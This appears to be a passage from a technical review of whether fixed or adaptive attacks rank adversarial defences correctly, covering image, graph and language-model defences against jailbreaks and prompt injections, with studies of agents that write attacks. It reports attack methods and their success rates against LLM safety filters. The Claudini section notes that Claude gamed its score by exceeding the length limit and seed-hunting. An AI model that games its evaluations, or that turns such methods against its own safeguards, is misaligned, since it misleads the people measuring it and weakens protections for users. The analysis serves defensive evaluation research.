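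These measures do not tailor the attack to each defence. Hong and colleagues chose only attacks that work on many kinds of model. That makes the experiment repeatable, but an attack well suited to SmoothLLM may be poorly suited to PrimeGuard. The difference between the two defences' attack gaps then remains in the comparison even when everything else matches. JailbreakBench allows attackers to adapt, but its results then depend on who chooses to attack each defence and how skilled they are.

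The standardised results are therefore more conclusive about weak defences than about strong ones. Attacks not designed for GradSafe still succeeded against it 36.8% of the time on average, and a better attack would only raise that rate. The same attacks averaged 6.9% against PrimeGuard, but an attacker who studied how it assesses prompts might get far more through.

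## Whether fixed attacks rank defences correctly

PrimeGuard ranks second on Hong and colleagues' platform. A tailored attack might succeed against it much more often, but PrimeGuard would lose its place only if the same effort gained less against the defences ranked below it. Fixed attacks may overstate the robustness of some defences more than others, which matters more for a comparison than the overstatement itself.

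### Errors of level and errors of order

Suppose three image classifiers have true robust accuracies of 50%, 40% and 30%. A fixed attack that overstates each by 20 points gives 70%, 60% and 50%, which are all too high but still rank the classifiers correctly. If the attack instead overstates them by 5, 10 and 40 points, the figures become 55%, 50% and 70%, and the least robust classifier ranks first.

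If a fixed attack overstates the robustness of every defence but keeps them in the right order, it can mislead someone deciding whether a defence is good enough to rely on, but not someone choosing between two defences. The order can be right even if the attack overstates some defences more than others. For example, if the true attack success rates against three language-model defences are 80%, 60% and 40%, and a fixed attack succeeds half as often against each, the measured rates are 40%, 30% and 20%, which halves the gaps between the defences but doesn't change their order.

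Sometimes a better attack reduces accuracy to zero or close to it, leaving little or no difference to rank. The JPEG defence, for example, led an undefended classifier by 15 points until a direct attack reduced its accuracy to 0% as well. Two of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, k-Winners-Take-All and The Odds are Odd, also ended at or near zero. These results prove that the original scores were badly wrong, but not that a fixed attack ranked a worse defence above a better one.

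Nobody knows the defences' true robustness, so studies have to compare their ranking under a fixed attack with their ranking under adaptive attacks. The adaptive results are also only bounds, so a change in ranking is strong evidence, but not proof, that the fixed attack ranked the defences incorrectly.

### Seven defences for graph networks

The clearest changes in the ranking of defences come from outside images and language. A graph neural network classifies items joined by links, such as research papers that cite each other, using the features of each item and its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes links.

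In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, usually the most cited of their kind. They built white-box attacks for each defence and compared it with an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN). They also tuned all eight networks for robustness, so that no defence would fail because of a poor configuration.

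The score combines accuracy over a range of attack sizes. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a classifier that ignores the links, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives the scores on Cora ML, a citation network, when the attacker changes links after training.

| Network | How it resists altered links | Attack built for the GCN | Attack built for this network |
|---|---|---|---|
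| Soft-Median-GDC | Combines neighbours with a kind of median instead of an average | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNNGuard | Filters out links between dissimilar items as it computes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between dissimilar items beforehand | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the table of links with a simplified version | 0.28 | 0.02 |
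| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up set of links during training | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Undefended GCN | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All seven defences beat the undefended network under the attack built for the GCN, but only three do when each faces an attack built for it. ProGNN then ties with the undefended network, and Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN fall below it. GNNGuard drops from second place to seventh out of eight, while Soft-Median-GDC stays first.

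The comparison favoured the defences over the baseline because the attack was built for the undefended GCN, which made it adaptive against that network but fixed against every other model. Reusing attacks made on an undefended model gives any defence this advantage, even one that does nothing useful.

Earlier attacks on graphs tended to add links between dissimilar items, and GNNGuard filters out such links. Attacks built for GNNGuard relied more on deleting genuine links, which a filter cannot restore. When the target was a single item, deletions made up about 14% of the changes in attacks on GNNGuard and 2% in attacks on the GCN. The attacks that defeated SVD-GCN added links to items that already had many, because its simplification step tends to preserve such links.

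A larger collection of fixed attacks would not have corrected GNNGuard's rank. When each network is scored on the most damaging of the attacks built for the other seven, GNNGuard scores 0.36 and still comes second. SVD-GCN scores 0.25, about the same as the GCN's 0.26, although the attack built for SVD-GCN lowers its score to 0.02. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend their collection of altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warn that it cannot replace an attack designed for the defence.

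When the attacker changes links before training, the order changes again, but the defences' scores differ less. GNNGuard scores highest under the attack designed against the GCN, at 0.26, but drops to 0.10 under the attack designed against GNNGuard itself. When each model faces its own attack, six of the seven defences score between 0.10 and 0.13, and the GCN scores 0.12.

The adaptive ranking is also imperfect, partly because the defences did not all receive the same effort. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Results also varied with the data. GRAND did well on Citeseer, another citation network, but less well on Cora ML. Even so, GNNGuard led ProGNN by 0.12 under the GCN's attack and trailed it by 0.06 under attacks designed for each defence, so only a much stronger attack on ProGNN would restore the original order.

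### An image defence that overtook adversarial training

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an image defence from 2024, makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It needs no adversarial training. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and got similar AutoAttack results. They then strengthened their own attack in stages, always within the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset.

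| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

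The rule for combining predictions caused much of the gradient masking, and random noise made it worse. The rule returns the third-highest score for each class after two rounds of rescaling, and gradients through it don't reliably show what will change the answer.

This changes the defence's rank as well as its measured accuracy. The study tested only one defence, but good measurements of adversarial training already exist for comparison. At 61.8% under AutoAttack, the new defence appeared to beat both standard adversarial training, which Croce and Hein had measured at 44.04%, and the version with extra unlabelled images, at 59.53%. At 10.9%, it is far below both. The figures come from different samples of test images, but that cannot account for a difference of more than 30 points.

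This defence makes random choices, so RobustBench would not have ranked it. The original attack also failed the test with planted adversarial examples, finding them only 60% of the time.

Adaptive attacks can also err in the other direction, making a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Changes could therefore grow to ten times the permitted size, and the measured accuracy was too low. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. Without such a check, a faulty adaptive attack can make a good defence rank below a bad one, because the measured accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack.

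### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which fall into four families:

- Prompting defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds optimised safety text.
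- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that run alongside the model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information that the attacker should not have. Data Sentinel checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data. MELON runs the task again with a different request and looks for actions that don't depend on what the user asked.

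Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences. Their success rate against Meta SecAlign was 96%, compared with a reported 2%. They succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

These figures don't show how the twelve defences rank. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure as far as they could, and warn that the results are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". RPO's 98% comes from requests for harmful text, while Meta SecAlign's 96% comes from an agent that reads messages and uses tools, so the two-point difference doesn't show which is safer.

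### The same seven defences on several models

Nasr and colleagues also tested seven of the twelve defences on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. These results are much more useful for studying how the defences rank. The fixed attack was a standard message template from the benchmark. The adaptive attack was an automated search that revised its text in response to the system's behaviour, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Each cell below gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the adaptive attack's.

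| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Llama-3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 35%, 100% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 25%, 100% | 0%, 69% |
| Protect AI | 15%, 90% | 31%, 94% | 0%, 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26%, 94% | 35%, 99% | 0%, 75% |
| Model Armor | 28%, 90% | 33%, 82% | 0%, 56% |
| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 49% |
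| MELON | 0%, 89% | 23%, 95% | 0%, 71% |

On Gemini, changing the attack mainly changes the defences' scores rather than their order. PIGuard and MELON do best under both attacks, and the undefended model does worst. The order changes more on Llama, where Prompt Sandwiching goes from third-best defence to worst and Model Armor goes from sixth to second.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeds, so it cannot be used to rank the defences. The search's success rate ranges from 47% against Spotlighting to 81% against Protect AI. A reader who saw only the fixed attack's results might conclude that all the defences were perfect or that none was needed.

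Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist injections. With no other defence added, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time on Meta SecAlign and 35% of the time on ordinary Llama. The search succeeded 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 4, and few people would choose a model based on so small a difference.

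Seven defences form 21 pairs, and the published scores show how many of these pairs keep their order when the attack changes. The rows for graph networks use the Cora ML results.

| Test | Same order | Reversed | Tied under either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph networks, links changed after training | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Graph networks, links changed before training | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 15 | 3 | 3 |
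| Llama-3.3 70B | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 | 21 |

If the fixed scores contained no information about the adaptive order, about as many pairs would be reversed as unchanged. The results on Llama are close to that, and those on Gemini are clearly better. But many of the reversals on language models are tiny. On Gemini, Prompt Sandwiching falls behind PromptGuard by one point under the search, which is less than the 1.25 points that one scenario out of 80 is worth.

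Among pairs of defences that differ by at least ten points under both attacks, all six on Gemini and six of the seven on Llama keep their order. But 11 of these 12 unchanged pairs involve PIGuard, so the fixed attack identified one unusually resistant defence and revealed little about how the other six compare.

PIGuard led, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed to 39%, from 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like this would keep their advantage if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

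The one large reversal on Llama is between MELON and Model Armor. The fixed attack succeeded less often against MELON (23%) than against Model Armor (33%), but the adaptive search succeeded more often against MELON (95%) than against Model Armor (82%). The search that reached 95% had full knowledge of how MELON works. Without that knowledge, the search reached 76%, which would have left MELON ahead. The ranking under adaptive attack therefore depends on how closely the attacker studied each defence, a problem that fixed attacks were meant to avoid.

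Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If that were generally true, fixed attacks would rank defences almost backwards. Meta SecAlign fits the description, but on Gemini the two defences that scored zero against fixed attacks, PIGuard and MELON, were the two hardest to break.

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that testing against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". These comparisons mostly support that claim, although a fixed attack that often succeeds can still expose a weak defence.

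### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Representation-level defences read or alter a model's internal activations. Re-evaluations have sharply revised the claims for two of them, but neither case provides much evidence about whether fixed attacks rank defences correctly.

Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert activations that lead to harmful output before the model can produce it. Nasr and colleagues measured a 100% attack success rate against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on both models that its designers had released. Nasr and colleagues' attacker could only write text, while Schwinn and Geisler's could alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model. At a 100% success rate, Circuit Breakers cannot rank above an undefended model under either attack.

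JBShield checks a model's activations for signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking. Its designers modified attacks to evade it and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar measured an average attack success rate of 46.2% across five settings, with a maximum of 53.4%. They measured up to 30.7% against a version that adjusts the activations instead of blocking the prompt.

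Those percentages exclude requests for which the attack failed to produce a candidate prompt. In the strongest setting, it produced 88 candidates from 100 requests, and 47 of them (53.4%) worked. Even counting the other 12 requests as failures, the attack succeeded on 47% of all requests.

JBShield's 47% and Circuit Breakers' 100% don't show that JBShield is about twice as good, because the models and attacks were different and nobody ran the two defences side by side. JBShield also isn't a direct test of fixed attacks, since the designers' 0% came from an attack they had adapted themselves. That adaptive attack was weak, which made the measured attack success rate far too low.

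### The data that would decide

Testing whether fixed attacks rank defences correctly requires fixed and adaptive scores for many defences on one model, with the same requests, judge and limits on the attacker. The graph study has this structure, so the changes it found in the ranking are convincing. For language models, the AgentDojo results come closest, but they compare one fixed template with an automated search. Nasr and colleagues report that the search varies a lot between runs, and they ran it only once per scenario.

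Eighty scenarios are also too few. If two defences have the same success rate p and each faces n independent scenarios, the standard error of the measured difference is

√( 2 · p · (1 − p) / n )

If two defences each score about 90% on 80 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so a five-point lead could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 450 scenarios per defence, or fewer if the analysis compared results scenario by scenario. The study would also need a model and an attack budget for which the scores don't all bunch at 0% or 100%. GPT-5 Mini met that condition for the search but not for the template.

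Hong and colleagues' results for nine defences on open-weight models already provide much of the fixed-attack half of such a dataset. Building an adaptive attack for each defence, and running it on one of those models with the same requests and judge, would give 36 pairs of defences to check. It would also show whether PrimeGuard keeps its second place under adaptive attacks.

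## Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their evidence was that no single strategy breaks every defence. This rules out a fixed attack, but not a program that examines each defence and chooses a strategy to suit it. Such a program would let researchers standardise the procedure while still tailoring the attack to each defence, and anyone could rerun the procedure.

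Let P(f, B) be the attack that program P produces for defence f with budget B. The measured difference between defences f and g is still the true difference plus the difference in attack gaps, which is now G(f, P(f, B)) − G(g, P(g, B)). Using the same program for both removes differences in human skill, but the comparison is fair only if the program leaves about the same attack gap on each. A program that breaks many defences can still produce a wrong ranking if it is much better at breaking some kinds than others.

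### Searching over known techniques

Hand-built adaptive attacks tend to reuse the same parts. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, collected those parts and wrote a tool that searches for a good combination. The tool has to choose:

- one of eight attack algorithms, along with settings such as the number of steps, random restarts and averaging over a defence's random choices;
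- a change that makes the network easier to attack, such as deleting a layer or using the gradient of a simpler function in its place (the BPDA method);
- a loss, which may aim for any wrong label, aim for a particular one, or match the scores of an ordinary image from another class.

The tool first tries each possible change to the network with a standard attack and keeps the change that works best. It then tests 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It then searches for a second attack for the images on which the first fails, and a third for those on which both fail. The tool uses the altered network only to compute the adversarial images, which still have to fool the original defence.

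Yao and colleagues compared the search tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, the search lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did, and on the other 14 the results were about the same. The gain depended on the kind of defence. It was never more than 0.08 points on five leading RobustBench networks, all variants of adversarial training. On a defence that detects and rejects adversarial images, accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 39.54% under the search. The best of the RobustBench networks scored about 62.8% under both, so the detector was about 15 points ahead of it under AutoAttack but 23 points behind under the search.

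The tool also did fairly well against three hand-built attacks that Yao and colleagues had left out of the search space.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector just described | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, another detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

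When the tool could combine eight attacks instead of three, accuracy on the first detector fell to 26.87%, lower than the hand-built attack had pushed it. But the tool's parts came from earlier attacks, so it should do best on defences that fail in familiar ways. Yao and colleagues accept that their search space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

The results varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs, but consistent results can still be inaccurate. Yao and colleagues also tested k-WTA with adversarial training at half the usual limit on pixel changes. The search reduced accuracy to 63.56% with the normal time limit, and to 17.70% with 30 seconds per image. The tool's normal time limit therefore led it to overstate this defence's robustness by at least 45 points.

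### Agents that attack research code

A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack without a fixed list of parts to build it from. To test how well agents do this, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. They started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and used a simple classifier, then GPT-4o, to narrow these down to 1,652 that might describe a defence. They then selected by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, so they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

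The agent received the defence's code, a correct way to run it, and 1,000 images. It had to return copies of the images altered within the usual limits, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level. Carlini and colleagues guided the agent through four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying a one-step gradient attack, and extending that attack to many steps.

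| Model | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The 13% is approximate because the paper gives the count as 6 out of 51 in one place and 9 out of 51 in another. The newer model did better on real code but worse on the exercises, so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on real defences. Even a perfect attacker would probably not score 100% on the real code, since several of the 51 defences are adversarially trained networks that may be too robust to fall below half their normal accuracy.

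Many failures had little to do with how robust the defence was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a form it could attack, and made 22 of them differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Ranking defences by these results would therefore favour those that use outdated software.

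People had already broken some of the same defences by hand, so we can check how close the agents came to those results. The next table shows the lowest accuracy that any agent reached.

| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% or less |
| Purification that makes predictions agree across altered copies | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Purification with a generative model | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
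| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

The agents nearly matched human experts on two defences and had almost no success on the other two. The figures for hand-built attacks come from other studies, which may have used different copies of the defences, but that can't explain differences of 50 points or more. On TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the best agent reached 57.2%. An evaluator who relied on the agents would have ranked the two defences they failed to break far above TRADES, although hand-built attacks put both below even standard adversarial training.

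The choice of model also mattered. On k-WTA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone reduced the defence's accuracy to 2.0%, but accuracy was 58.4% when it took advice from o3-mini. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are probably well below what current agents could achieve. Current agents may still be much better at breaking some kinds of defence than others, and only tests could rule this out.

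### Agents that devise new attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the narrower job of writing better algorithms for attacking language models whose weights the attacker can read. Each agent started with 33 published methods and their results, then proposed a new method, tested it within a fixed amount of computing, looked at the outcome and tried again. The final scores came from targets the agent had not seen.

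One test attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 held-out harmful requests, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best agent-written methods from two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80%. Another test used prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best agent-written method succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after conventional software had tuned its settings.

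The agents had developed the method used on Meta SecAlign entirely on other models, so strictly speaking it was not an adaptive attack. Both targets were also ordinary networks with usable gradients. The agents improved the search but never had to work out which part of a defence was blocking it, which is much of the work in building an adaptive attack by hand.

*Claudini* attributes most of the progress to recombining published methods and tuning their settings, with few new ideas. This supports Yao and colleagues' view that a program can achieve a lot with existing parts, but it also means an agent's performance depends on what it starts with. Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 2.12 when it began with only one published method and internet access, and 0.12 when it had the full library (lower is better). Results also varied widely between agents on the same task. Kimi K2.6 and Opus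 4.6 reached held-out losses of 0.24 and 0.26, GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64, which was worse than the 2.45 from conventional tuning of a published method.

Late in one run, Claude began to game the score by exceeding the length limit and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on held-out targets. An automated evaluation therefore needs hidden test cases and limits that the agent cannot change.

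*Claudini* argues that withstanding this kind of automated research should be the "minimum bar" for any new defence. That is a reasonable use for a strong but uneven attacker, because any defence it breaks is weak. Ranking the defences it fails to break requires much more evidence about the attacker.

### Automated search compared with people

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human attackers on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The human attackers came from a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

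This comparison exaggerates the human advantage. The search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while many people tried each scenario independently. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied a lot from run to run and expect that several runs would do much better. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). The real figure would be lower, because the search would tend to fail repeatedly on the harder scenarios.

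The people were at a disadvantage in other ways. They didn't know whether a defence was present, while the search received the detectors' confidence scores when it attacked filters. The human results do show that all 29 systems had weaknesses, and that one run of the search missed nearly a third of them.

A competition is good at finding weaknesses, but its results are a poor basis for ranking defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. The difference probably reflects who took part and what they had learned from earlier attempts, rather than Spotlighting making the model that much easier to attack.

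### Uneven skill under equal rules

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that standardises the procedure in the way described above. For each defence, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews which injected messages have worked so far, suggests why the others failed, and writes a new one. It has six rounds and receives only each message's success rate. The attacker is black-box, but it raises the same question of fairness as a white-box one.

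Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, and their results for two filters on GPT-4o mini show that the choice of attacker can change which defence looks better. The fixed template from AgentDojo succeeded 0.0% of the time against PIGuard and 12.6% against DataFilter, so PIGuard looked better. Four earlier automated attackers got the same number of attempts as AutoDojo. The best of them on each defence succeeded 18.1% of the time against PIGuard and 5.7% against DataFilter, so DataFilter looked better. AutoDojo succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard and 33.4% against DataFilter, which put PIGuard ahead again.

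AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed template, mainly against weak defences, because its rules require a message that differs from all its starting examples. That would make the weak defences look stronger than they are, but an evaluator can correct for this by running both attacks and keeping the higher success rate.

Low attack success rates are harder to interpret than high ones. Against three defences that restrict the actions an agent may take, AutoDojo succeeded at most 11% of the time on any type of task. These defences may be robust, or rewording a message may be the wrong way to attack them. Ma and colleagues make a good case that two of them, ROPE and CaMeL, resist rewording by design because they track where information came from, although four of the six researchers also helped design ROPE. Their argument assumes that the defences' policies are correct, so a better test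 would look for mistakes in those policies.

Automated attackers can perform worst against the defences that look strongest. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model from its own successes. Against a strong defence almost every attempt fails, so the attacker has little to learn from and soon stops trying different approaches. Yin and colleagues changed the training to keep the attacker exploring and to learn more from rare successes, and found that leading defences were still vulnerable. An attacker trained without these changes would have made those defences look better than they were, much as PGD does when a defence hides the gradient.

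*AutoPI* (2026) points out that an evaluation can also overstate robustness by omitting an attack technique, however well it adapts the ones it includes. An attacker that is strong in one setting can also be weak in another. In tests for *APEX* (2026), which introduces another defence for agents, AutoDojo did little better than the original AgentDojo attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the designers left it out of their reported stress tests. They disclosed this and limited the finding to that combination. But if designers routinely choose which automated attacker to report, the procedure is no longer standard.

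### Testing the attacker before using it

Defences that people have already broken provide a way to measure how uneven an automated attacker is. The tester gives the program each defence without the paper that broke it, and runs it with the same budget every time. If h is the best attack known for defence f, then

G(f, P(f, B)) ≥ M(f, P(f, B)) − M(f, h)

The program's gap is at least the right-hand side, because h may also have missed some adversarial examples. A program suitable for ranking would have small gaps on every kind of defence in the test, including detectors, randomised defences and purification.

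The results above give a rough version of this test. At its normal settings, Yao and colleagues' search left gaps of at least 13, 2 and 3 points on the three defences with hand-built attacks. On k-WTA with the smaller pixel limit, the gap was at least 45 points. The best agents in Carlini and colleagues' study left gaps of about 2, 3, 52 and 73 points on the four defences in the table. With either attacker, a ten-point lead for a new kind of defence would be weak evidence that it was better.

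A modern version would need several runs on each defence, since one unusual run could distort the gap. It would also need to guard against agents that had seen the published attacks during training. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the paper that broke a defence didn't improve its success rate much. A more capable agent, however, could copy the attack. Testers could use defences broken after the model's training cutoff, or plant adversarial examples in a modified network, as Zimmermann and colleagues did.

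The result would apply only to the version of the program and model the testers used. Companies replace their models often, and a new one can be better at breaking some defences and worse at others, as the two Claude models were. Keeping an open-weight model as the attacker would solve that problem, but designers could then tune their defences against it, as they once did against PGD. Testers would have to keep repeating the check on newly broken defences to see whether the attacker was still effective.

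## How much effort and access the attacker should be given

Given more time per image, Yao and colleagues' search tool lowered the accuracy of one version of the k-Winners-Take-All defence by more than 45 additional percentage points. The longer search came closer to the true worst case, but researchers disagree about whether a defence deserves some credit for making the attacker work longer.

### The case for a well-resourced attacker

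Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, however much it knows about the target. They want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They cite Kerckhoffs in support, although his principle is usually taken to be about the attacker's knowledge rather than its compute. Ample compute matters because an attack with a small budget may stop early, and it is then unclear which inputs survived because the defence protects them and which survived only because the attacker gave up.

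A defence may still rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if the difficulty is great enough. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a cluster testing a million billion keys per second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure in the sense that encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

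Cryptographers limit the attacker's computation, but they define security against every attacker within that limit, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. A designer who reports that an attack took a day has measured only one method, and someone may find a faster one. Attacks also usually take less effort after the first success. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN, a graph defence, but anyone who has the finished attack can skip that work.

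### The case for counting the cost

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) considers two defences whose accuracy falls to zero under the same attack, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. It counts the second as more resistant, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

Requiring 90 more gradient steps does little to stop a white-box attacker, who runs the attack on their own copy of the network, where the extra steps take little compute and nobody is monitoring them. Requiring more attempts is more useful when the target is a language model behind a company's interface. Luo and Han limit their attackers' queries because each query costs money and repeated suspicious requests may reveal the attacker. They also note that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations, which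 can make later attempts harder.

The two positions can be written with one formula. Let M(f, a) be the measured robust accuracy of defence f under attack a, as before, and let B be the attack budget. Then

R(f, B) = min over attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B of M(f, a)

As B grows, R(f, B) falls or stays the same, but never goes below the true worst case R(f). Nasr and colleagues care about R(f, B) when B is very large, while someone who considers the attacker's effort wants to know it for every B.

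Plotting a defence's accuracy against attacker effort still requires a good attack. If the most efficient known attack that breaks a defence takes 100 iterations, the true minimum is 100 or fewer. The reported effort is therefore an upper bound, as the reported accuracy is, and a designer can inflate it by testing with an inefficient attack. Finding the most efficient attack may take as much skill as finding the most damaging one.

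### How the budget changes the order

Dong and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with 15 attacks. Two of the classifiers had no defence. For each pair of classifier and attack, they plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change and, if the attack runs in steps, also against the number of iterations or queries. To get the first curve, they searched for the smallest change that fooled the classifier on each image, then counted how many images it still classified correctly at each limit.

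Which of two forms of adversarial training is more accurate depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, standard adversarial training had 87.3% accuracy and TRADES had 84.9%. When a many-step gradient attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. Under white-box attack, TRADES still led at a limit of about 13 levels (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), but standard adversarial training led at about 38 levels (0.15).

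The second crossing has limited practical importance because both networks were trained for changes of about 8 levels, and 38 is nearly five times that. But it shows that calling one network "more robust" is incomplete without stating the limit on the changes. A larger limit also enlarges S(x), the set of permitted images, so the true worst-case accuracy changes as well as the measured accuracy. The crossing may therefore be a real change in which network is better.

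Extra iterations, by contrast, leave S(x) unchanged and only help the attacker search it, so a crossing along that curve comes from a change in the attack gaps. The next table gives accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, with every attack limited to changes of at most 8 brightness levels. NES and NATTACK use only the classifier's scores and can make up to 20,000 queries.

| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | NES | NATTACK |
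|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex, trained so that its robustness can be proved | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| RSE, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP, a group of networks trained to differ from one another | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

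After one gradient step, ADP is level with standard adversarial training and 19 points ahead of Convex. After many steps, it is 36 points behind standard adversarial training and 22 behind Convex. It is hard to think of a white-box attacker who has the network's weights but time for only one step, so the one-step result is a weak argument for ADP, even for someone who thinks comparisons should account for the attacker's effort.

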